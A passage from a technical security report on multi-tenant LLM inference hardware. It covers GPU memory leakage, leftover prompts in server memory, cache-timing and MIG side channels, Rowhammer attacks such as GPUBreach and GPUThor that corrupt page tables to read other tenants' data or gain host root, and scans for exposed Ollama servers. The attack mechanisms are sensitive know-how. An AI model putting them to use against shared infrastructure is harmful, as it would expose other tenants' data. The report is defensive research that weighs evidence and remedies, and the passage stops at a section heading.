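The amount depends on the size of the GPU. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large consumer card, has 84 processors with 64 KiB of local memory each, and the 7-billion-parameter model in the demonstration had about 33 layers:

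84 × 64 KiB = 5,376 KiB, or about 5.5 MB per GPU call

33 × 5.5 MB = about 181 MB per query

Most of the data left in memory is fragments of weights and intermediate results, which don't directly reveal what the model wrote. Trail of Bits reconstructed the model's replies in two stages.

The listener first collected enough fragments of the weights to identify the model, about 80 MB in one pass through its layers. If the model was public, the attacker could then download the rest. In *LeftoverLocals*, the paper on this research, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) state that the attack requires an open model the attacker can obtain. A provider's private model would therefore have been harder to eavesdrop on.

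The listener then waited for the output layer, the last step before the model chooses a token. This layer multiplies a short list of numbers by a large table of weights. The table, about 128 MB, was far too large for local memory, but the attacker already had it from the public model. The list was about 4 KB, so it fitted in local memory and the listener could steal all of it. The attacker repeated the multiplication to obtain the same token as the victim, and did this for each token to reproduce the reply as the model was writing it.

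The stolen replies had some errors but were still easy to understand. If the listener ran twice in a row, it recorded a token twice, and if it ran too late, it missed one. Sometimes a slightly damaged list produced a related word, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name.

However, the researchers had changed the victim's software. The model ran in llama.cpp, a popular open-source inference program, whose own code for this multiplication kept only partial results in local memory. The researchers replaced that code with a version that kept the whole list there, as they say optimized GPU code often does. They write that more complicated mathematics would achieve the same result with the original code, but they chose the simpler route. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence that local memory leaked, but somewhat weaker evidence that an attacker could have read the replies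 of an unmodified llama.cpp server.

The attacker also had to use the same GPU while the victim's model was running. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs in a way that allowed this, but could not confirm it because the providers publish little about their systems.

NVIDIA told the researchers in September 2023 that its devices were not affected, which agrees with the researchers' own test. Trail of Bits suggests that earlier studies of NVIDIA cards had made the company aware of such leaks. This is plausible because Di Pietro and colleagues had reported a leak from the same kind of memory ten years before.

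### AMD's fixes and a second flaw

Trail of Bits found that Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs after each computation. But Mesa used a separate GPU program to do this, so another tenant's listener could run before the memory was cleared. To prevent this, the GPU has to run the computation and clear the memory as one step that nothing can interrupt.

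AMD responded with a new operating mode that, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*, stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default, so an operator who only installs the new driver remains exposed. AMD expects the mode to slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several processes at once. It expects the slowdown to grow with the number of processes, so the operators who most need the protection would also lose the most performance.

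AMD began releasing the fixes in May 2024 and was still adding to them in July 2025. Its main data-center cards received them at different times:

| Card | Fix between virtual machines | Fix between processes on one system |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | Host driver, May 2024 | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| MI300A | Not applicable | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| MI250 | Not applicable | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI210 | Host driver and firmware, June 2025 | ROCm 6.3.1 |

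Owners of some older AMD consumer cards waited longer for a fix. In July 2025, AMD still listed the Windows fix for its Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 series as planned for October, almost two years after it learned of the flaw.

In February 2025, AMD disclosed a separate flaw, CVE-2024-36353. Its Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear global memory, so one process could read data that another had left there. Because the KV cache is in global memory, this leak could expose much more of a conversation at once than LeftoverLocals. AMD rated the flaw medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10.

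Most professional AMD inference servers were probably safe. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* lists the Instinct data-center cards, from the MI100 to the MI300X, as unaffected, and AMD doesn't believe the flaw affects products that use ROCm. The affected products include consumer and workstation Radeon cards and many processors with built-in graphics, which people also use to run smaller models. Linux 6.10 and AMD's May 2025 Linux driver package contain the fix. AMD tells customers to contact the company about three Radeon PRO cards that it lists as data-center products, the V520, V620 and V710.

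### What NVIDIA drivers clear now

NVIDIA's public documentation does not describe in one place how memory is cleared, so the evidence comes partly from its developer forum. In the thread *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, a developer described a server that requested 16 GB for its KV cache before each run and freed it afterwards. The first request took 20 to 30 milliseconds. A request made shortly after the memory was freed took 300 to 400 milliseconds, but one made after a one-second pause took 20 to 30 again.

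This pattern suggests that the driver clears freed memory in the background and makes the next request wait if the clearing isn't finished. One participant in the thread believed that newer versions of CUDA clear memory before reusing it. The clearing that Maurice and colleagues had found can't explain the delay, because persistence mode was on and the driver stayed loaded. In another forum, a user replying to the question *What are the initialised values of numba.cuda.device_array()?* also recalled that CUDA clears new memory to prevent leaks between users and processes.

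NVIDIA's driver code also supports this. The copy published by DragonFly BSD, an open-source operating system project, includes a dedicated memory scrubber, so NVIDIA has deliberately built clearing into the driver, whereas the clearing seen in 2014 was a side effect.

The older kind of clearing still exists. According to NVIDIA, starting a GPU can take one to three seconds because error correction requires its memory to be cleared, but this clearing doesn't happen if the GPU is already running. It therefore can't protect one tenant from the next on a server that keeps its driver loaded.

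The evidence is uneven across the events an operator might rely on:

| Event | Does the driver clear GPU memory? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPU starts with error correction on | Yes | NVIDIA's documentation |
| Another process receives freed memory | Very probably | Delays on an A10; developers' statements |
| A process exits | Very probably, before another process gets the memory | Follows from the case above |
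| An administrator changes MIG partitions | Not established | The scrubber's code refers to MIG, but that doesn't show when it runs |
| A GPU moves to another virtual machine | Not established for current drivers | Data leaked in 2014 and 2016 |
| The same process reuses its own memory | Not reliably | Delay disappears when the process keeps the memory |

Moving a GPU between virtual machines is a special case because each VM has its own driver. If an operator shuts a VM down abruptly, its driver may not get to clear the GPU's memory, which leaves the clearing to the provider or the next VM's driver. Providers who rely on clearing in either of the cases where it has not been established should run the marker test on their own hardware and repeat it after driver updates.

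### Reuse inside one server process

The developer with the slow requests told CUDA to keep freed memory in a pool that belonged to the process. The delay disappeared, probably because the driver no longer had to clear memory that never left the process. Inference software commonly pools memory this way because requesting it from the driver is slow.

A memory pool does not expose data to other processes, but an inference server can reuse memory that still holds one customer's data when it serves another. The driver can't distinguish between the customers. If a bug makes the server read memory before filling it, the old data can be revealed, as could happen with vLLM's conversion of GGUF weights.

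In an old forum post, *Memory cleared after cudaFree*, a developer on Linux freed some GPU memory, requested it again and found the old values. A single program was reading its own data, so the result is not evidence of a leak between processes.

The same problem exists in the host's memory, where a server keeps prompts as readable text. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama measured it in September 2026 with a set of tests called LLAnalyzer (*The Illusion of Local Privacy*, 2026). They ran llama.cpp on their own workstation and put a new random identifier in each prompt. After the model answered, they copied the server's memory and searched it for the identifiers.

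Each request left 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt. The researchers then had twelve tenants use the same server one after another and searched its memory once afterward. They found prompts from 11 of the 12, in 110 copies totaling about 10.8 MB of text. They ran this sequence only once, so the share could differ considerably on another server, but old prompts clearly survived later requests.

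Using a debugger, they traced the copies to ordinary steps in handling a request:

1. The server receives the request and extracts the prompt from it, which creates new copies of the text.
2. It inserts the prompt into the model's chat template. When the text outgrows its space, the program moves it to a larger one and releases the old space without erasing it.
3. The server discards its temporary copies after using them. The memory allocator, the part of the program that hands out memory, keeps the space for later requests with the text still in it.

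The leftover data has more than one cause, so a single fix does not remove it all. Ibrahim and colleagues changed llama.cpp to erase the KV cache and some of the buffers that held prompts. This reduced the number of leftover copies from 110 to 78 and the amount of leftover text by 69%. They could still recover prompts from 11 of the 12 tenants, because one surviving copy is enough to reveal a prompt.

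Erasing the KV cache changed response times by less than 0.6%. This figure doesn't include the effect of erasing other copies of the text. Finding all the copies is probably harder than erasing them.

An attacker must be able to read the server's memory to exploit these leftover copies. Ibrahim and colleagues assumed a program running under the same user account as the server, which on a container host could be an intruder who has already taken over the server. Such an intruder could read new prompts as they arrive, and the leftover copies would also expose prompts from before the break-in. Bleeding Llama, the Ollama flaw, let outsiders read part of this kind of memory without a break-in, so leftover copies make such flaws more damaging.

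Moving work to the GPU did not remove the text from host memory. The researchers repeated the test with part of the Qwen3.5-9B model on a GPU and found nine identifiers in host memory after one request and 16 after two more. The server still has to receive the prompt and turn it into tokens on the host, whichever chip runs the model.

### Saved conversations and cached prompts

Servers also keep some data on purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether one customer could access data that llama.cpp had kept for another. Its server program, llama-server, has an optional feature that saves the state of a conversation and restores it later, so the model does not have to process the whole conversation again.

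The researchers gave two clients different valid API keys. The first client saved a conversation containing a secret. The second then asked the server to restore that conversation, and succeeded in all 200 trials. The server checked that the second client had a valid key, but apparently didn't check whether the conversation belonged to that client.

To see text from a restored conversation, the second client had to ask the model to continue. The model repeated the secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen each repeated it in all 50 of their trials, Nemotron in 25 and Phi-4 in one. Phi-4's low figure offers little reassurance, because the attacker had already obtained the conversation and could try other questions.

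Clearing memory would not fix this flaw, because the server was meant to keep the data. The server needs to record which customer saved each conversation and deny everyone else access to it. Until it does, operators who serve several customers should leave the feature off.

Prefix caching also avoids repeated work, by reusing the KV cache when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. The reply then starts sooner, and another customer can measure the difference. The researchers timed 50 requests whose beginnings were in the cache and 50 whose beginnings were not, for each model:

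| Model | Time to first token, cached | Time to first token, not cached |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 318 ms | 2,998 ms |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 20 ms | 786 ms |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47 ms | 1,150 ms |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 35 ms | 980 ms |

The two groups of times did not overlap for any model, so a simple cut-off separated them perfectly, even over a real internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. In a simulation, the cut-off still worked perfectly when the researchers added random delays with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, but it began to fail for all four models at 500 milliseconds.

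The attacker learns less from response times than from a restored conversation, because the times can only confirm a guess about how someone's prompt began. The attacker therefore needs a good idea of the text beforehand. This could work for a standard letter or form in which only a name changes, but is unlikely to work for a long, original message. The tests ran on servers the researchers controlled, and response times on a busy commercial server would probably be less regular. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents customers from testing guesses about each other's prompts this way, but the server then has to process shared text more than once.

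### Clearing, restarting and resetting

Operators can try to remove leftovers themselves between tenants. Maurice and colleagues tested several ways of doing so on NVIDIA cards in 2014, by writing a marker, taking one action and then searching for the marker:

| Action | Error correction off | Error correction on |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another user | Marker found | Marker found, unless the driver reloaded |
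| Restart the operating system | Marker found | Not found |
| Reset the GPU | Marker found | Not found |
| Replace the virtual machine | Marker found | Not found |
| Turn the machine's power off and on | Not found | Not found |

Restarting the operating system alone didn't clear the data because the card still had power. Current NVIDIA drivers probably clear memory better in the first of these cases. The results still show that a reset doesn't necessarily erase memory, so operators should find out which step does.

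Maurice and colleagues also tried a cleaning program that requested as much GPU memory as it could get and overwrote it with zeros. They then read the card's whole memory by a route that bypassed the driver's memory management, and found data the program had missed. Earlier use had fragmented the free memory, and the driver did not give the program every fragment. An operator who checked only the memory the program had received would have thought the card was clean.

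Before it ends, each GPU program can erase the local memory it used. Trail of Bits recommended this for GPUs that have no fix but warned that it is difficult in practice. The code is often deep inside mathematical libraries, and a compiler may remove the erasing step because nothing reads the memory afterwards.

Stopping the inference server cleared data from host memory more effectively than erasing selected buffers. In the test with Qwen3.5-9B, waiting ten seconds removed none of the nine identifiers, but Ibrahim and colleagues found none of them in the memory regions they examined after the server stopped. They caution that the physical memory may still have held the text for a while. Another ordinary process should not be able to read that text, because the operating system gives new processes only zeroed memory. An attacker who controls the host might be able to.

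A provider can't restart a server between requests in the same batch, and restarting it between tenants means reloading the model each time. A separate server process for each tenant is more practical where the data is sensitive. It keeps one tenant's leftover data out of another's process and lets the provider stop a tenant's process when that tenant leaves.

Restarting does not delete copies on disk. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a version of LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, that wrote prompts to a readable log file, and they could still find the prompts there days later. After they turned off the setting `logSensitiveData` and restarted the program, new prompts no longer appeared in the files they searched. They found no such copies from Ollama. To remove a tenant's data, an operator therefore also has to delete the server's logs and saved conversations.

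## Laboratory attacks between tenants who share a GPU or server at the same time

Clearing memory protects data only after its owner has finished with it, so a tenant can still attack a neighbour whose work is running on the same GPU or server. Researchers have demonstrated two kinds of attack. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures something that both tenants affect, such as how long a memory access takes, and infers what the neighbour is doing. This may reveal which model is running or how long its answers are, but not their content. In the second kind, the attacker corrupts the tables that keep tenants' memory apart and then reads the neighbour's data directly.

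Researchers often first test a side channel as a covert channel, by having two cooperating programs use it to send each other messages. The transmission rate roughly indicates how much information can pass between tenants. A covert channel is also dangerous in itself, because an intruder in a container without network access could use one to pass a stolen key to an accomplice in another container.

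### Signals that cross MIG partitions

MIG partitions still share the last level of the address-translation cache. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) used this shared level to send more than 25,000 bits per second between partitions, even while the victim was training a neural network.

*PAGE404* concerns another shared component, the memory access counters in NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an Arm processor and a GPU in one module. The GPU can read the host's memory directly, but its own memory is faster, so the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each 2 MB region of host memory. After 256 reads of a region, the driver moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read last into GPU memory. The GPU has only 256 of these counters, and all MIG partitions share them. When a new region needs a counter and none is free, the hardware reassigns one from another region and that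 region's count is lost.

A program in one partition can use this to signal to a program in another. The receiver reads one of its own pages almost enough times to have it moved, then pauses. During the pause, the sender stays idle to send a 0, or reads enough regions to take over the receiver's counter to send a 1. The receiver then reads its page a few more times and records a 0 if the page moves or a 1 if it stays. This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. A variant that used two groups of counters reached 15,500 bits per second, with an error rate of about 5%.

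The researchers found a second signal in the driver, which all the tenants' containers share. The driver carries out each move, so a move takes longer when another tenant keeps the driver busy. As a covert channel, this signal was slightly slower than the first and worked in only about half of all runs. It was more useful for spying because it worked on victims running unmodified software, whereas spying through the counters required the researchers to first change how the victims' programs allocated memory.

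The researchers recorded these delays and used them to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Most of the models were small, with around a billion parameters or fewer. When the researchers trained their classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. They could also identify which of 25 benchmark programs a neighbour was running only on the CPU, with up to 89% accuracy.

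They also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. The estimate covers both the prompt and the answer, although *PAGE404* describes it as prompt length. The 20 test prompts had only 8 to 18 tokens each, while the answers had 9 to 128, so the estimate mostly reflects the length of the answer. The test used a single small model that handled one request at a time.

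NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it does not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse-grained and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers answer, correctly, that the attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink, since the signals come from the counters and the driver. NVIDIA's point that the leak is coarse-grained is stronger, because none of the experiments recovered any prompt text. Finer measurements may be possible, though, and the researchers outline a way to count a victim's memory accesses to within 5%. Closing the leak would require separate counters for each partition and a driver that keeps tenants from delaying each other.

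In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) found a leak on an H100 data-center GPU involving the level-2 cache, which MIG does divide. They confirmed that one partition cannot push another's data out of this cache, the method most cache attacks use. However, launching a GPU program in one partition triggers a memory barrier, an instruction that makes earlier memory operations finish before later ones, and this slows certain reads in the other partitions.

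An attacker who times such reads can tell when a neighbour launches GPU programs. Language models launch them in characteristic patterns, which differ between prefill and decoding. Gu and colleagues could use these patterns to identify the model and estimate the number of input and output tokens. They reported the leak in June 2025, and NVIDIA asked for a three-month embargo, which it lifted in October. AMD's MI300X can be divided in a similar way, but the researchers had no AMD card to test.

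Giving each tenant a virtual machine does not remove these signals either, because the tenants still share the underlying hardware. MIGraine, another 2026 attack, uses the delays that occur when several tenants' programs need data that is not yet in GPU memory. According to *PAGE404*, it works across MIG partitions even when each partition belongs to a separate virtual GPU. Jin, Guo and Zhang also used the address-translation caches of virtualized NVIDIA GPUs to spy on one virtual machine from another.

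### Timing from one GPU to another

Tenants who each have a whole GPU may still share the host's memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this shared memory to observe a language model on one GPU from another GPU in the same server, in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. The attacker sent the model no requests, unlike a customer who times replies to find out which prompts are in a server's cache.

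When a GPU writes to host memory, its data passes through an IOMMU, hardware that translates the addresses a device uses and limits which parts of host memory it can reach. A GPU that writes to many different pages causes many lookups in the IOMMU's translation tables. Because these tables are also in host memory, the lookups compete with other GPUs' traffic at the memory controller, the circuit that handles access to the memory chips. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own buffer and times the reads, which take longer while the victim is writing.

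The number of pages written to matters more than the amount of data. At a steady 4 GB per second, writes spread over a large area delayed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds compared with writes to a small area. The delay disappeared when the researchers switched off the IOMMU and returned when they switched it back on. Switching it off would be a poor remedy because the IOMMU also keeps a compromised GPU out of most of the host's memory.

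A longer answer keeps the delays going for longer. Song and colleagues learned the relationship from one run of the victim's server and applied it to a fresh run. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, meaning that they put the answers in almost exactly the right order. Several conditions make this less alarming than it sounds:

- The researchers had set the length of each answer in advance. When the model decided for itself when to stop, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.
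- The attacker first has to work out where one request ends and the next begins. This succeeded in six of nine runs with the larger models, and the 0.99 applies only when it succeeds.
- Requests had to arrive at least a couple of seconds apart, and the method failed when the model handled two at once. A busy inference server that batches requests would defeat it.
- The model has to write to host memory steadily, as happens when some of its weights are kept there because the GPU is too small.

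The researchers could not detect a production setup of vLLM that saved its KV cache to host memory through LMCache, a caching program. The attacker did no better than chance in any of the four configurations they tried, probably because vLLM's writes came in short bursts and averaged too little traffic. This result matters to operators because the vulnerable arrangement is mainly a way to run a large model on cheaper hardware. The attack also requires the host's memory to be under load. The attacker can supply that load, but an operator could notice the effect.

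The same timing can reveal whether the model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. The best result, using 44 prompts on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, was a balanced accuracy of 0.955, where 0.5 is guessing. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack scored 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs and failed in a third. It was unreliable on Llama and detected nothing on Mistral, which answered most of the forbidden prompts at full length. When the attack works, the attacker learns that another tenant asked for something the model refuses to provide, which could be sensitive even if the attacker doesn't know the wording of the request.

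Song and colleagues tested two defences. The first places tenants who distrust each other on separate memory controllers, which in practice often means separate processor sockets. A victim lengthened reads by 336 nanoseconds when it shared the attacker's controller, but by only 0.3 nanoseconds when it used the other one. The second defence pads the victim's writes so that they always cover the same area of memory. With 256 MiB of padding, the attacker's accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.47, no better than guessing, even after the attacker retrained against the defence.

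Separate controllers are the safer choice. The researchers tested only whether padding stops the attacker from telling a small area from a large one, not whether it hides how long an answer takes. They also did not measure how much either defence would slow a real service.

### Bit flips that open up other tenants' memory

Rowhammer can give an attacker access to the data itself, because it changes bits in memory that the attacker has no permission to write. GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge and arranges the bits in rows. Each access activates a row. If a program activates the same row very often, charge leaks from the rows beside it, and a bit there can flip before the memory next restores the charge. GDDR6, the memory on many workstation cards, restores every row within 32 milliseconds. The chips also detect frequently activated rows and refresh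 their neighbours early, but they can track only a limited number, so attackers access decoy rows to use up that capacity.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first Rowhammer attack to flip bits in a graphics card's own memory. The attack ruined a model's accuracy by changing its weights, but could not read anyone's data. NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn on error correction (TechRepublic, *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*).

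Members of the same Toronto group then aimed the bit flips at page tables, which record where each program's data is in GPU memory and are stored there themselves. A program can reach only the memory that its own page tables point to. In the *GPUBreach* attack (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a flipped bit makes an entry in the attacker's page table point to another page table instead of ordinary data. The attacker can then edit that table like any other data and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

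In one test, the victim used an NVIDIA encryption library while taking turns on the GPU with the attacker. The victim's secret key was in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds at a time, and the attacker recovered it in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. Language-model weights were easier to steal because they stay in place. The researchers also altered one instruction in a mathematical library on the GPU, which reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%. Checking the models' weights would not have revealed the change.

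An attacker can then take over the host, because a page-table entry can also refer to host memory. With the IOMMU on, the GPU could access only the buffers that NVIDIA's driver uses to communicate with it, but the driver did not check some of the values it read from them. The researchers changed a value that set how much data the driver copied, which made it write past the end of a buffer in kernel memory, and they used this to gain root. The IOMMU worked as intended, but it cannot protect a driver that fails to check data in buffers the device is allowed to access.

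This last step does not require a second tenant on the GPU, so a customer with exclusive use of a card could go from an ordinary container to root on the host, much as in the container escapes described earlier. If the GPU were assigned to a virtual machine with its own driver, the same step would probably give control of only that machine's kernel.

The researchers demonstrated the bit flips on one card, the RTX A6000, with error correction off. They found two cloud providers that rented out such cards that way by default, probably because error correction takes 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. The attack also needs unified memory, a feature that moves data between host and GPU automatically. To take over the host, the attacker must also learn kernel addresses some other way. Tenants are exposed whether they take turns on a GPU or share it through MPS. The researchers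 list exposure under MIG and confidential computing as unknown.

NVIDIA said it might update its Rowhammer notice, and Google paid a $600 reward. Changing the driver to check everything that comes from the GPU and to store page tables away from users' data would help without new hardware.

Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also corrupt GPU page tables. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) says that GDDRHammer changes the last level of the tables, while GeForge changes the directory one level above. Both can reach all the host's memory, but only if the IOMMU is off. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about the two attacks, shows that GeForge can give an ordinary user root on the host. Turning on the IOMMU would therefore confine both attacks to the GPU, but they could still read other tenants' data there.

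### How GPUThor gets past error correction

All of these attacks produced few bit flips, and error correction could repair them. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more. Earlier attacks had accessed the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target, which leaks more charge before the chip responds. The table compares the attacks on the RTX A6000, with error correction off for the bit counts:

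| Attack | Bit flips per GB | Takes over host with IOMMU on? | Works with error correction on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No, only damages data | No |
| GeForge | 18 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes, with a triple-bit error | Yes |

The researchers concluded from the card's behaviour that NVIDIA's error correction uses one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip somewhere else, so the hardware flips a fourth, correct bit and reports a successful correction.

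With error correction on, four of the A6000's memory banks produced 94 double-bit errors and one triple-bit error. The triple-bit error raised no alarm, and the researchers used it to gain root on the host with the IOMMU on. A double-bit error does raise an alarm, but programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them, and the attack needs less than one millisecond to change the host's memory. Of the 94 double-bit errors, 26 were in positions the attack could use. The double-bit attack requires the IOMMU to be off, which the researchers say is common on Ubuntu.

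The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates the result. It says that the attack gained root with error correction on for four cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), but the researchers showed this only on the A6000. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn error correction on. The demonstration shows that an attacker can take over the host despite error correction, but it assumed a single user on the machine, so it did not test whether one tenant could steal another's data.

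Error correction is still worth having. GPUThor's complete attack on the A6000 took about a minute without it, but with it the researchers needed four days to find usable errors before they could run an attack that took less than two minutes. An operator who watches the card's error counts has a fair chance of noticing during those days. The counts may not reveal every attack, though, because the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and the hardware records triple-bit errors as corrected.

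Even failed attempts can do damage. Double-bit errors occurred about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. If a reset takes about 20 minutes, the card is out of service more than a fifth of the time. After nine such errors in one memory bank, in less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as faulty and eligible for replacement.

The researchers told NVIDIA about their findings in April 2026, and The Next Web reports that the company issued a security notice on August 21. A lasting fix needs stronger error correction or memory that counts accesses to each row.

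### Which results apply to data-center GPUs

Large inference services mostly use GPUs such as the H100, whose memory is HBM, stacked chips beside the processor, instead of GDDR. The attacks differ in how much they say about such hardware:

| Attack | Hardware tested | How tenants share | Attacker's needs | Data gained | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PAGE404* | GH200 (HBM) | MIG partitions | Ordinary GPU program; earlier recordings of known models | Which model; rough token count | NVIDIA: not a security issue |
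| *Behind Bars* | H100 (HBM) | MIG partitions | Ordinary GPU program | Which model; token counts | NVIDIA acknowledged it and asked for an embargo |
| Song and colleagues | RTX workstation and server cards | A GPU each, one memory controller | Victim that steadily writes to host memory | Answer length; sometimes refusals | None known |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 (GDDR6) | Taking turns on one GPU | Error correction off; unified memory on | Keys, weights, root on the host | NVIDIA: may update its notice; Google: $600 reward |
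| GDDRHammer, GeForge | RTX A6000 and others (GDDR6) | One GPU | Error correction off; IOMMU off to reach the host | GPU memory; host memory | NVIDIA's general advice to turn on error correction |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000, error correction on | Single user | Days of preparation; IOMMU off unless a triple-bit error is available | Root on the host | NVIDIA security notice |

The MIG side channels are directly relevant because researchers found them on HBM hardware. The leak in *Behind Bars* exists on an H100 in an ordinary server. *PAGE404* uses counters that are part of how the GH200 shares memory with its processor, so its result may not extend to such an H100. The timing attack between GPUs has not been shown on HBM cards, but the delay arises in the host's memory, so the GPU's memory type should make little difference if the server and the model's traffic are similar.

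Nobody has shown a Rowhammer attack on an HBM data-center GPU. GPUThor found no bit flips on the one HBM card it tested, the A30. It also found none on several GDDR cards that providers use for inference, including the A10, L4 and L40, so its attacks do not work on every GDDR card. A different access pattern might still succeed on the cards that showed no flips. NVIDIA says in its notice that several GPU generations may be affected, including Hopper, to which the H100 belongs.

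If someone finds bit flips on such cards, newer protections would stop only part of the attack. NVIDIA's server GPUs from the A100 onward can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which would spare other tenants most of the crashes. But their error correction is still about the same strength, so a triple-bit error could also go undetected on them.

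## Scans for exposed model servers and leaked keys

An attacker must be on the same machine to spy on a neighbour's GPU, but anyone on the internet can use a model server left open. A thief with a working API key doesn't need to find a server. Researchers have scanned the internet for open servers and searched public code and container images for keys. Their counts of open Ollama servers vary from about 10,000 to 300,000, mostly because they counted different things.

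### How a scan recognizes a model server

A scanner tries to connect to a large range of internet addresses, records the replies and checks each one for a fingerprint, a feature that distinguishes one program from others. Ollama, for example, normally listens on port 11434 and answers a plain web request with "Ollama is running". Most researchers use search engines such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys, which constantly scan the internet and let users search the replies, instead of running their own scans.

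Hou, Han and colleagues searched FOFA for 15 kinds of AI software on April 20, 2025 (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025). They found 320,102 services, including 155,423 Ollama servers, 6,077 vLLM servers and 4,234 llama.cpp servers. Their searches combined port numbers with page titles and other parts of the servers' replies, and they checked some of the results by hand.

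A fingerprint that relies on Ollama's usual port misses every server that uses a different one. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) draws on scans of all 65,535 ports and reports more than a quarter of Ollama servers on other ports. Some used a neighbouring port such as 11435, and others used a seemingly random one. Censys suspects their owners were trying to hide them.

Fingerprints can also match the wrong thing. Hou and colleagues looked for a chat program called Jan by searching for "Jan" in the titles of pages on port 3000, which could match unrelated pages. Honeypots cause a larger error. These decoy servers, which security researchers run to attract and record attackers, deliberately imitate real software.

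### Where the figure of 175,000 comes from

Ibrahim and colleagues queried Shodan on July 4, 2026, and found 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers. News reports and studies often repeat a much larger figure, about 175,000 Ollama hosts. It comes from *Silent Brothers*, which SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) published with Censys on January 29, 2026.

The larger figure, 175,108, is the number of different hosts the scans recorded over 293 days, no matter how often each one appeared. About 36% of them, or 63,000, appeared only once. Another 13% appeared more than 100 times each and produced 76% of all observations. This group is about the size of the "persistent core" of 23,000 hosts that SentinelLABS describes.

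The total number of observations gives a rough idea of a typical day:

7.23 million observations ÷ 293 days = about 24,700 observations per day

If the scans recorded each reachable host about once a day, about 25,000 hosts were reachable on an average day. That assumption is plausible because hosts in the most frequently observed group averaged about 240 observations each. The estimate is close to the 21,100 hosts that Censys found on a single day in September 2025 and not far below the Shodan count of July 2026.

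A running total can also count one server several times if its address changes. Many home internet providers change their customers' addresses, and a cloud server may get a new one when it restarts. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on telecom companies' networks, which include home connections. SentinelLABS does not say whether it could recognize a machine that returned under a new address.

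Honeypots inflate single-day counts too. More than half of the 21,100 hosts were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of the Amazon hosts offered at least 49 different services. No host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, offered more than 26. Few real servers run dozens of unrelated services, so Censys removed every host with more than 45, which left about 10,600. This crude filter may have removed some real servers and kept honeypots that imitate only Ollama, but neither SentinelLABS nor Ibrahim and colleagues describes filtering out honeypots. Amazon also hosted 88,257 of the services that Hou and colleagues found, so their count may include many honeypots.

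| Source | Date | What the number covers | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 20, 2025 | Matches in FOFA's index | 155,423 |
| Censys | September 2025 | One day, all hosts | 21,100 |
| Censys | September 2025 | The same day, without suspected honeypots | About 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, published January 2026 | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | "Internet-facing instances" | About 300,000 |
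| Ibrahim and colleagues | July 4, 2026 | Matches in Shodan's index | 32,723 |

The table doesn't establish a trend, because no two rows use the same method at different times. The Shodan search found about a ninth as many servers as Cyera had reported two months earlier with its warning about Bleeding Llama. Some owners may have closed their servers after the warning, but most of the gap is more likely due to a difference in method. A range of 10,000 to 35,000 is a better estimate of the number of Ollama servers reachable on one day than 175,000.

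Even fewer servers answer prompts from strangers. Censys sent two short questions to the models on the 10,600 servers it found, asking about their purpose and their prompt. About 1,500 servers answered at least one. The true number may be higher, since others may have been too slow to respond. Some answers revealed what the owner used the server for, such as religious guidance or mental health support.

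A scan gives little evidence of what an intruder could reach through the server. SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertised "tool calling", and describes such systems as able to run code and use other software. However, Ollama's label means only that the model can output requests to use tools. The application that uses the model has to run the tools, so an open Ollama server with the label may have none connected to it.

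### The settings that open a server

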